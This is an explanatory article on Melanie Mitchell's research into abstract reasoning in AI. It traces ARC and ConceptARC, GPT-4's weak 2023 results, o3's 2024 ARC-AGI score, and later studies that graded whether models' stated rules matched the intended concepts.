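# Melanie Mitchell on Abstract Reasoning in AI: GPT-4, o3 and Whether Her Skepticism Moved

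## The ARC puzzles and why Mitchell's group built ConceptARC

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. She studies abstraction and analogy, which is how people and machines take an idea from one situation and apply it in another that may look quite different. She is also a prominent skeptic of claims that AI systems already do this the way people do, and much of her evidence comes from small puzzles made of colored grids. In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did far worse than people on an easy set of these puzzles. In December 2024, the company's o3 scored 87.5% on a harder set. How much the o3 result should count against Mitchell's doubts depends on what the puzzles measure and what a right answer proves.

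Mitchell has worked on that problem since the 1980s, when she and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of her doctoral advisers, built Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) gives an example: if abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? A solver that has learned only "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" will answer ppqqrrst. The better answer is ppqqrrtt, which requires treating each pair of letters as a single unit. Hofstadter called this kind of shift "conceptual slippage". He and Mitchell wanted to model how a concept stretches to fit a new case. On this view, a program that cannot stretch a concept has not really grasped it. Mitchell still has this concern. "You want the right answer for the right reason," she told Quanta Magazine in *Is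 AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), because otherwise people cannot trust the system.

### How an ARC puzzle works

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the grid puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The name became ARC-AGI in 2024, and ARC-AGI-1 once later versions appeared. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, which he called tasks. Each task has a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, and each demonstration pairs a grid with a transformed version of it. The solver must transform a new grid, the test input, by the same rule. Most tasks have one test input, but a few have two or three. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. People see the colors, while most programs receive rows of digits from 0 to 9, one digit for each color.

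One very small puzzle, which Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, use as an example, asks for the color in the middle of a single row. A puzzle of the same kind, with invented grids, looks like this in digits:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 2 7 2 2 | 7 |
| Demonstration 2 | 4 4 4 1 4 4 4 | 1 |
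| Demonstration 3 | 3 6 3 | 6 |
| Test input | 5 5 8 5 5 | ? |

Every output is a single cell, so the rule seems to pick one color from the row. In the first demonstration, the output is 7, the color of the middle cell. The outputs of the other two demonstrations, 1 and 6, are also the middle colors of their rows. "Output the middle color" therefore fits all three demonstrations, and for the test input it gives a single cell of color 8.

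The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, without a list of answers to pick from. A partly correct grid earns no credit. Under Chollet's original rules, the solver gets three tries at each test input and learns after each try only whether it was right. It must solve every test input in a task to get credit for the task.

Under pass@k scoring, a solver gets k attempts at a test input and receives credit if any one of them is right. Chollet's rule is pass@3. The ARC Prize, a competition that began in 2024, reports pass@2, and Beger and colleagues report pass@1. Extra attempts can raise a score enough to make comparisons across these rules misleading. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the solver's expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A solver with a 40% chance per attempt would score 40% at pass@1, 64% at pass@2 and 78% at pass@3.

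ARC requires no language and no facts about the world. Chollet assumed only "core knowledge", a small set of ideas that the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others regard as innate or learned very early. These ideas include objects (touching cells of the same color belong together, and a thing persists when something else covers part of it), small numbers (counting up to about ten, more and fewer, largest and smallest) and basic geometry (lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside). Chollet also lists a sense of goals, since some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful action, but he acknowledges that a solver may not strictly need it. Mitchell leaves it out when she lists what ARC assumes.

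The small number of demonstrations follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is about how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes to the measure

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts on the task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in during training. Generalization difficulty is how much the solution the test requires differs from the one that was good enough in training. A program that has practiced on a million similar puzzles may be very skillful and still rate poorly, because the practice counts as experience, which is in the denominator. So Chollet wanted a test on which nobody could get a high score just by using unlimited training data. He designed the tasks by hand, because a solver could reverse-engineer a program that generated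 them, and he kept 200 of them private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

These restrictions were a large part of ARC's appeal to Mitchell. In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, an early 2023 post in her newsletter, she called forming concepts and abstractions the most important open problem in AI, and thought a system that could solve ARC puzzles in general would be a significant step toward solving it. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) lists three things that made the benchmark useful: little or no training on the domain, only a few demonstrations per puzzle, and modest use of computing power. Computing power matters because a program can also solve a puzzle by trying thousands of candidate rules. Chess computers win in roughly this way, searching through enormous numbers of moves, while a strong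 human player recognizes the kind of position on the board. "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024).

### Shortcuts and the RAVEN precedent

A second rule also fits the middle-color puzzle above. In every demonstration, the middle color is the only one that appears exactly once, so a solver that outputs the color that appears once gets both the demonstrations and the test input right without any notion of a middle. On the row 9 5 5 5 5, it would answer 9, but the middle color is 5. Such a rule is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the given examples without the concept that the test's designer wanted to measure. Chollet called his own claims for ARC highly speculative and said they might fail if the puzzles had "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

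Researchers had already seen a serious case of this with RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight candidates. College students got about 84% right, and neural networks later outperformed people.

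As Mitchell recounts in her 2021 review, another research group then found a flaw in RAVEN's answer choices. The generator made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape, shading or size. If three wrong answers differ in shape, two in shading and two in size, at least five of the eight candidates still have the right value for each attribute, so choosing the most common shape, shading and size gives the answer. The group trained a network on the candidates without the array that poses the problem, and it scored about 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

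Mitchell concluded that accuracy alone can mislead. In 2022 she and Victor Odouard tested programs that had beaten people on RAVEN, using problems that varied one chosen concept at a time. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the programs, though accurate on the original test set, showed signs of not having learned general abstract concepts. ConceptARC applies the same method to ARC.

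### One concept, many puzzles

Chollet had not organized ARC by concept. A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may understand counting, or it may have found some other strategy that works in that instance, and telling which requires a planned series of further counting puzzles. A 2020 contest on the Kaggle platform illustrated the problem. The winning program solved 21% of 100 hidden tasks by searching through chains of 142 hand-written grid operations until one chain turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. Its author said, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." Many ARC puzzles are also difficult even for people, and Moskvichev and colleagues worried that such a hard benchmark could hide real progress on simple concepts.

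For ConceptARC, Mitchell's group chose 16 concepts that appear in Chollet's published puzzles. They made 10 new tasks for each concept, with three test inputs per task, for a total of 30 test inputs per concept and 480 in all. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) divides the concepts into eight that determine which part of a grid matters, such as Above and Below or Inside and Outside, and eight that are operations, such as Copy, Count and Clean Up. The tasks keep ARC's format, with two to four demonstrations, but each uses its concept in a straightforward way so that people should find it easy. People scored above 80% on every concept when given three attempts at each test input. Unlike Chollet, Mitchell's group scored each test input separately, so a solver could earn partial credit on a task.

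Three of the Sameness tasks show how much a single concept can vary. In one, each grid contains several objects, and the output keeps only those with the same shape. In another, each grid contains lines, and the output keeps only those that run in the same direction. In the third, a gray line divides the grid into two parts, and the output contains both parts if they are identical and only the left one if they differ.

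A program might solve the shape task by counting the cells in each object and keeping the objects with equal counts. Counting fails on parallel lines of different lengths, and on a divided grid whose halves have equal numbers of colored cells in different arrangements. The divided-grid task also uses sameness differently, as a condition that determines how much of the grid to keep. To solve all three tasks, a program needs either the general idea of sameness or a separate trick for each.

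Mitchell's group built all the tasks by hand, from their own intuitions about human concepts, because they did not believe that a program could produce interesting and diverse variations on a concept it didn't already understand. Mondorf and colleagues, two of whom work at the Santa Fe Institute, have since partly disproved this. Their generator combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, within constraints specific to each concept. They used it to make 1,600 new tasks and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator recognized the intended concept in almost 97% of cases. People still supplied the understanding, since they wrote the constraints. But the generator does get around two weaknesses of ConceptARC, which has only ten tasks per concept and has been public since 2023, so a recent model may have been trained on its tasks.

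### What a high score was supposed to show

Moskvichev and colleagues explained what success on ConceptARC would mean when no machine was close to achieving it. If a system did well on a range of examples that varied in complexity and degree of abstraction, they wrote, this would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept in a generalizable way". They thought an agent that solved most or all of the tasks in one concept's group was likely to have a rich understanding of that concept. They acknowledged that a few tasks allow shortcuts. In some, for example, the correct output is a copy of the test input, which a program may produce by default. They made many variations on each concept for this reason, and thought a program relying on shortcuts was "highly unlikely" to solve most or all of the tasks in a group.

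This is a claim about evidence and likelihood, and it sets no pass mark. It applies to each concept separately, so a system that fails most of the tasks on, say, Order or Count does not satisfy it, even with a respectable average over all 480 test inputs.

Averages can hide inconsistency within a single task too. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new tasks ten test inputs and tried them on several open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The most accurate model got 63% of the test inputs right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Some of the errors may be mistakes in applying a correct rule, and others may come from a rule that works only on certain grids, but both kinds lower the score equally.

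In the 2023 study, Mitchell's group judged machines by their output grids alone. The researchers asked people to describe their solutions in words, but left analyzing those descriptions for later. The evaluation therefore relied heavily on the variety of the tasks. The group had judged that variety by shapes and colors, as people see the puzzles, but the programs received digits. Puzzles that look unrelated to a person can share a pattern in their digits (the right color might always have the lowest number, for instance), and human intuitions about sameness or counting would not help a designer notice it.

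## GPT-4 on ConceptARC and the first doubts about o1, 2023 to October 2024

The first ConceptARC results, in May 2023, showed a wide gap between people and machines. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online and excluded 67. Of those, 55 gave empty or nonsensical explanations, and 12 failed at least two of three very easy tasks used as attention checks. The other 415 each attempted about 17 tasks in roughly 45 minutes, with one test input per task and three guesses at it. Typically 8 to 14 people attempted each input.

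The group gave the same test inputs, also with three guesses, to the top two programs from the 2020 Kaggle contest and to a text-only version of GPT-4. People got 91% right, the winning Kaggle program 52% and GPT-4 19%, according to the totals in a November 2023 follow-up, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev).

GPT-4 reached 25% at a higher temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Near 0, the model almost always selects the most probable next piece of text, so repeated guesses at a puzzle tend to be the same. At 0.5, the guesses vary more, which may have raised the score because GPT-4 was allowed three per puzzle.

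GPT-4 scored highest on Center, at 33%, and lowest on Extract Objects, at 3%, or one of 30 test inputs. It had trouble with different concepts than people did. People scored lowest on Order, at 83%, but GPT-4's 27% there was one of its better results. On Extend To Boundary, people scored 93%, the winning Kaggle program 77%, and GPT-4 7%. All of GPT-4's answers were properly formed grids, so formatting mistakes don't explain its low scores.

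Moskvichev and colleagues also looked at a sample of wrong answers. Some people had been careless, for example by making the output grid one row too large, and some had given up and submitted a blank grid. Others had clearly understood the concept but slipped in applying it. One person, on a Copy task, put the copied object in the right place but deleted the original. The Kaggle program's answer to the same problem showed no sign of copying. GPT-4's errors were also harder to interpret than people's, though the researchers didn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

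They concluded that the machines' low accuracy indicated "a failure to develop the abstractions that ARC is meant to test". They also called GPT-4's performance "impressive", because nobody had designed or trained it for such puzzles.

### A fuller prompt, and pictures instead of numbers

GPT-4's low score in the 2023 comparison had two obvious possible causes other than missing abstractions. Its prompt barely explained the task, while the human participants began with two training puzzles and unlimited attempts at them. GPT-4 also received the puzzles as rows of numbers, while people saw colored grids. Mitchell and colleagues tested both explanations in the November follow-up.

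In their new prompt, the researchers explained that a single rule transformed every input grid and that 0 meant an empty cell. They listed ideas the rule might involve, such as counting, symmetry and containment, and included a solved puzzle. When GPT-4 answered incorrectly, they told it so and asked for another answer, up to the limit of three. The score rose to 33% at both temperatures. Most of the gain came from a few concepts: at temperature 0, Top and Bottom 2D rose from 23% to 60% and Above and Below from 23% to 50%, while Order stayed at 27%. The first study had therefore understated what GPT-4 could do, by a lot on some concepts. But the improved score was still far below the human one, even with a prompt that named several of the concepts behind the puzzles.

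To address the second objection, the researchers tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. To limit costs, they used only the 48 simplest tasks, which had served as attention checks. They supplied each grid as a separate image because other layouts had produced no correct answers in early trials. GPT-4V couldn't reliably turn a picture of a grid into digits, so they asked it to describe the output grid in words.

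| | Full set (480 test inputs) | 48 simplest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| Winning Kaggle program | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, bare prompt | 19% (25% at temperature 0.5) | not tested |
| GPT-4, fuller prompt | 33% | 69% (65% at temperature 0.5) |
| GPT-4V, images | not tested | 25% without a solved example, 23% with one |

The human figure for the simplest tasks covers all 482 original participants, including those the first study excluded for failing those tasks. The model did much worse with images, which shows that people's advantage in 2023 did not disappear once a model received pictures. This doesn't fully answer the objection about fairness, because a model that misreads the grid will fail however well it reasons.

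GPT-4V sometimes described the right output grid but stated the wrong rule, and sometimes stated the right rule but described the grid incorrectly. Mitchell and colleagues scored only the grids, so they counted the first case as a success and the second as a failure. These mismatches became central to the group's 2025 retest.

The two studies measured accuracy under particular prompts. In the follow-up, Mitchell and colleagues went further, concluding that even with better instructions, GPT-4 "lacks basic abstract reasoning abilities tested by this corpus". That wording is too strong for a system that solved more than two-thirds of the simplest tasks and 60% of one regular concept group. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim that GPT-4 could not form abstractions *robustly*, or at a human level, which the scores support much better. They also left open the possibility that other prompts or ways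 of representing the puzzles might raise the scores.

### Changing puzzles that models could already solve

GPT-4 struggled with ConceptARC, but its predecessor, GPT-3, had done well on other analogy problems. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on letter-string puzzles, the kind Mitchell's Copycat program was built for. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most problem types, and the psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

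Mitchell and Martha Lewis, of the University of Amsterdam, suspected that similar problems in the training data might explain the result. They changed details of the problems that should not matter to a solver who understands the general idea, and tested people and GPT models on the new versions. They published a first paper in early 2024 and the full study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), that November.

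One change was to the alphabet. Suppose b and u trade places, making the order a, u, c, d and later s, t, b, v. If ijkl changes to ijkm, then qrst should change to qrsb, because b now follows t. A solver relying on the usual alphabet would answer qrsu. Other versions reordered up to 20 letters or replaced letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones, especially those with symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models all did badly (26% for people, 20% for GPT-4), so the contrast between them comes mainly from the easy problems.

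Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in number puzzles, three-by-three arrays of digits with one entry missing. With the gap in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 48% and people 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's or people's scores. A third test asked which of two stories was more analogous to a given story, and GPT-4's earlier results on it depended on the order of the choices. It was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 11 of 18 when it came second.

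Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had conducted the GPT-3 study, replied to the first version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that problems with a scrambled alphabet require counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the letters' positions, it did about as well as people. On this reading, GPT-4 could draw the analogy but, without code, could not keep track of the alphabet.

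The reply shows that failure on a task doesn't identify which ability is missing. But its experiment changed more than access to code. The version with code usually worked through the problem at length, while Webb and colleagues had told the version without code to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, and counting doesn't obviously explain why moving a gap in an array should matter so much. Lewis and Mitchell had not tried prompts that make models work step by step, or models trained to do so.

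### Mitchell's October 2024 post and the arrival of o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On October 21, two months before the o3 announcement, Mitchell published *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024), a post reviewing three papers on whether language models reason or adapt solution patterns memorized from their training data. Mitchell wrote that the difference matters because a system that depends on memorized patterns cannot be trusted on problems unlike those it has seen. By contrast, someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, and can soon learn to add in another base.

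The first paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), hypothesizes that because language models learn by predicting the next word, they might do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. When reversing a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely string. It also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of equal difficulty. In a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times less common online.

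Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the same ciphers to test prompts that show a model how to work step by step. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without such a prompt and averaged 32% with one. When the researchers restated the problem with numbers instead of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could do the required arithmetic.

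The errors suggested that several processes were involved. Because the alphabet wraps around, decoding a shift of k takes at least min(k, 26 − k) steps per letter. Accuracy generally fell as this number rose, as it would if every step carried some risk of error. But it jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps but is also the most common in training data. This suggests memorization. GPT-4's accuracy also varied from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models were doing a noisy form of genuine reasoning, mixed with memorization. Mitchell called the results intriguing but noted that they came from a single task.

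Only the third paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, tested o1. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In another set, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, the smaller of the two o1 models tested, subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

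| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as evidence that none of the models does genuine logical reasoning. For the strongest models, the results from changing names and numbers give that conclusion little support. They also concede in the paper's appendix that the declines from this change are not statistically significant under a test other researchers prefer. The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence, since they lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. But as Mitchell pointed out, the researchers did not test people on the altered problems. She guessed that many people would also make mistakes, but thought that people, perhaps unlike language models, could overcome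 them by deliberating.

Mitchell said little about o1 itself in the post. She mentioned its record scores on reasoning benchmarks and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether overreliance on memorized patterns will "doom" OpenAI's approach. She saw no consensus, since many papers showed what looked like sophisticated reasoning and many others showed that it broke down on unfamiliar problems. She also described o1 as trained directly on people's reasoning traces. OpenAI left out most details of the training in its public account, but described reinforcement learning, in which a model practices solving problems and training favors the attempts that succeed.

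More direct evidence about o1 appeared the same month, in a paper outside Mitchell's review. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview some of their earlier tests. It did far better than older models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning had reduced but not removed the models' sensitivity to probability.

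## o3's ARC-AGI result and Mitchell's test of how it was reached

On December 20, 2024, two months after Mitchell's review, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC competitions, had already tested an unreleased version, o3-preview, on 100 tasks that it keeps off the internet. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI ran the model repeatedly on each task and took the most common answer. With 6 runs per task, o3-preview scored 75.7%, and with 1,024 it scored 87.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacked o3's training in reasoning, had scored 5%.

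Each sample used about 55,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in both runs, so the extra computing power went to more attempts rather than longer ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what this cost. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimated in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the smaller run cost about $200 per task and the larger $20,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated using the price of a later model, o3-pro, and got $26 and $4,560. A person would do a task for about $5.

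OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training set, and ARC Prize could not test a version without that training. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different model as o3, which it had not directly trained on ARC. That model scored 53% on the same 100 tasks at medium reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The score doesn't show how much the ARC training had helped o3-preview, because the released model also had less computing power and OpenAI had tuned it for chat.

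### What Chollet and Mitchell made of the score

Chollet called o3-preview "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier language models store a huge number of small programs and fetch whichever one suits the prompt, so they fail when a problem needs a program they don't have. Making the models bigger had raised ARC-AGI scores only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. He argued that no amount of computing power would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level, and concluded that o3 could combine what it knew into a new program for a new task. He guessed that it did so by searching through possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising. But he did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

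Mitchell published *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* the day after the announcement. She called o3's performance "quite amazing". She had earlier written on the social network Bluesky that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose, but she now thought that phrase was wrong because a trained language model generates each chain of thought in an intelligent way. She thought "heuristic search", in which a program uses learned judgment to decide what to try, was a better description. She noted that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3 might simply be one language model writing out text, and she didn't know whether his guess or Chollet's was right.

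Mitchell still objected to the amount of computing o3 used, because ARC had appealed to her partly for needing little of it. Chollet and colleagues later acknowledged a related weakness in the benchmark. The entries in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search, so almost half the tasks may not require much abstraction. But her objection applies most strongly to the 1,024-sample run, which added only 12 points to a score already far above any earlier language model's.

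Mitchell was more interested in whether o3 had used abstractions that would generalize. She gave the example of a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The network got very high scores, but when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, it did dramatically worse. It had apparently learned which actions went with which patterns of pixels, without any idea of a paddle. To find out whether o3 was similar, she proposed testing or studying:

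- variations on particular puzzles
- problems that use the same concepts outside ARC
- how the systems work internally
- how well they can explain their reasoning in terms of the abstractions that the benchmark is meant to test.

She also wanted future benchmarks to have more than 100 private tasks and to limit computing costs, or at least to rank expensive and cheap systems separately.

Chollet's claim and Mitchell's question are compatible. A system can work out a rule for a puzzle it has never seen, as Chollet believed o3 had done, but that rule can still fail when the puzzle changes slightly.

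### The retest on ConceptARC

Mitchell's group tried the last of her proposals, asking models for their rules as well as their answers. Beger and colleagues posted the study in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and retitled it *Distinguishing Performance From Competence* in October 2026. They tested the released o3, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Because they did not test o3-preview, the study cannot directly show how that model solved its puzzles.

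Each model got one attempt at each of ConceptARC's 480 test inputs. In the textual setting it received rows of digits and the prompt ARC Prize had used for o3-preview. In the visual setting it received images. The researchers ran each setting with and without access to Python, a programming language, which a model could use to analyze a grid. For comparison, they went back to the data from 2023 and counted only people's first guesses, which were right 73% of the time. (The 91% in the original study allowed three.)

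| Right grids, one attempt, medium effort | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73% | |

o3 scored above the human average on text versions of a benchmark where GPT-4 had been far behind two years earlier, but it fell far below that average when the tasks were given as images. With images, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, and Python helped o3 and o4-mini because it let them run image-analysis software.

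### Grading the rules

A rule counted as correct-intended if it fitted the demonstrations and used the concept the puzzle's designers intended. If it fitted the demonstrations without using that concept, it was correct-unintended. Rules that didn't fit the demonstrations were incorrect.

In one puzzle, each grid contains several objects, and the solver has to remove the highest and the lowest. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only," and Claude gave much the same rule. Both rules were correct-intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the digits that stand for their colors, and remove the first two. This happens to work on all three demonstrations, so it was correct-unintended, but it produced the wrong grid for the test input. o3 proposed deleting every object of the smallest size, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

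Shortcuts sometimes give the right answer. On the middle-color puzzle, o3 stated the intended rule, but Claude got the right grid by looking for the least common color and using the digits to break ties.

The paper gives the results for o3 with text and Python as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
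| Correct-unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| All | 363 | 117 | 76% |

o3 produced a correct grid with the intended rule for 55.0% of the 480 test inputs, with an unintended rule for 15.8% and with an incorrect rule for 4.8%. So 99 of its 363 correct grids, or 27%, came without the intended rule. The share was 28% for Gemini and 19% for Claude. Among people's correct grids it was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the researchers couldn't classify.

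These counts support Chollet as well as Mitchell. o3 found a rule that fitted every demonstration for 86% of the test inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it could only retrieve stored solutions. But when the rule was unintended, o3 failed on the new grid almost half the time. Difficulty may explain part of that failure rate, if o3 tended to use unintended rules on harder puzzles.

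More reasoning did not make o3's rules more humanlike. Without Python, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy on text from 68% to 77%. Intended rules rose only from 257 to 262, while unintended rules rose from 99 to 136 and incorrect ones fell. The extra effort seems mostly to have replaced incorrect rules with shortcuts that worked, at least on the demonstrations.

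On images, the models did better when graded on their rules than on their grids. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the test inputs but got only 29% of the grids right. Gemini gave the intended rule for 24% and got 6% of the grids right. The models often recognized the concept but misread the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Accuracy overstated their ability to abstract on text and understated it on images.

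### How much the stated rules can prove

A model's description of its rule may not reflect how it reached the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched its stated rule, and in o3's text results 98% did. That makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still find the grid another way and then write a rule that fits. When the researchers ran o3 three times on 48 test inputs, its rule stayed in the same category for only 54% of them. The overall proportions were steadier, with intended rules at 60%, plus or minus about five points. So o3 often had access to the intended concept but didn't use it reliably.

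Members of Mitchell's team graded the rules by hand. One graded each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. This leaves room for bias, since the same group had designed ConceptARC and doubted that accuracy was enough. The team has published its data and grades, so other researchers can check them.

The human comparison is weaker, partly because about 19% of the human rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers came from shortcuts, 26% of human right answers would lack the intended rule, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true human figure could well be higher than 9%. The 2023 study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so o3's 61 unintended rules that failed can't be compared with human ones. The researchers did not test o3 at high effort, which they thought could produce more intended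 rules, though the change from low to medium effort gives little reason to expect it.

The models may also have seen ConceptARC, or puzzles like it, during training. ARC Prize thought it likely that the released o3 had some indirect exposure to ARC. Beger and colleagues looked for signs of this in a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as ! and @. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The change should not matter to a solver that understands the general idea. Symbols may be harder for a language model to process, but the result suggests that scores on the usual format overstate the model's ability.

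Some critics question the standard itself. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and knowledge, commented that the puzzles "expect you to discern the author's intent". A few demonstrations always allow more than one rule, and Beger and colleagues agree that an unintended rule is not an error. The digits that stand for colors also have an order, and a solver that never sees the colors has little reason to ignore it. Walrath and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, add that ARC mostly tests something close to perception, and that human brains evolved over 500 million years to group what they see. On this view, the models lack human visual habits, but not necessarily the ability to reason.

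This is a good objection to calling the models' rules unintelligent. It is a weaker argument for trusting them on new cases, given how often o3's unintended rules failed. Mitchell's group has moved somewhat toward the critics in its wording. In February 2026, the paper's abstract said the best models' rules were frequently based on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The October version refers to "less abstract, more domain-specific concepts", which describes how the models differ from people without implying that the models cheated.

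In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five newer models the 400 tasks in ARC-AGI-1's public training set and asked them to use each task's rule in five ways: write a program that applies it, judge whether examples follow it, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backward from an output grid to a possible input. Computer programs checked the answers, so no hand grading was needed. On the ordinary test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89%. The five models each passed all five of the new tests on between 21% and 58% of the tasks, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 new tasks that the researchers made by hand.

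Those drops are less dramatic than they look. A solver with a 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the chances were independent, and most of the models ran at low effort. The researchers also didn't measure how often people pass all five. A more telling result is that models frequently contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it, which someone who had understood the rule would seldom do.

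### Did the group move the goalposts?

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 largely met the standard Mitchell's group set in 2023. When it received the tasks as text and could use Python, it solved at least 70% of the test inputs for 14 of the 16 concepts. The group then graded the rules o3 gave and found that it still fell short of the standard.

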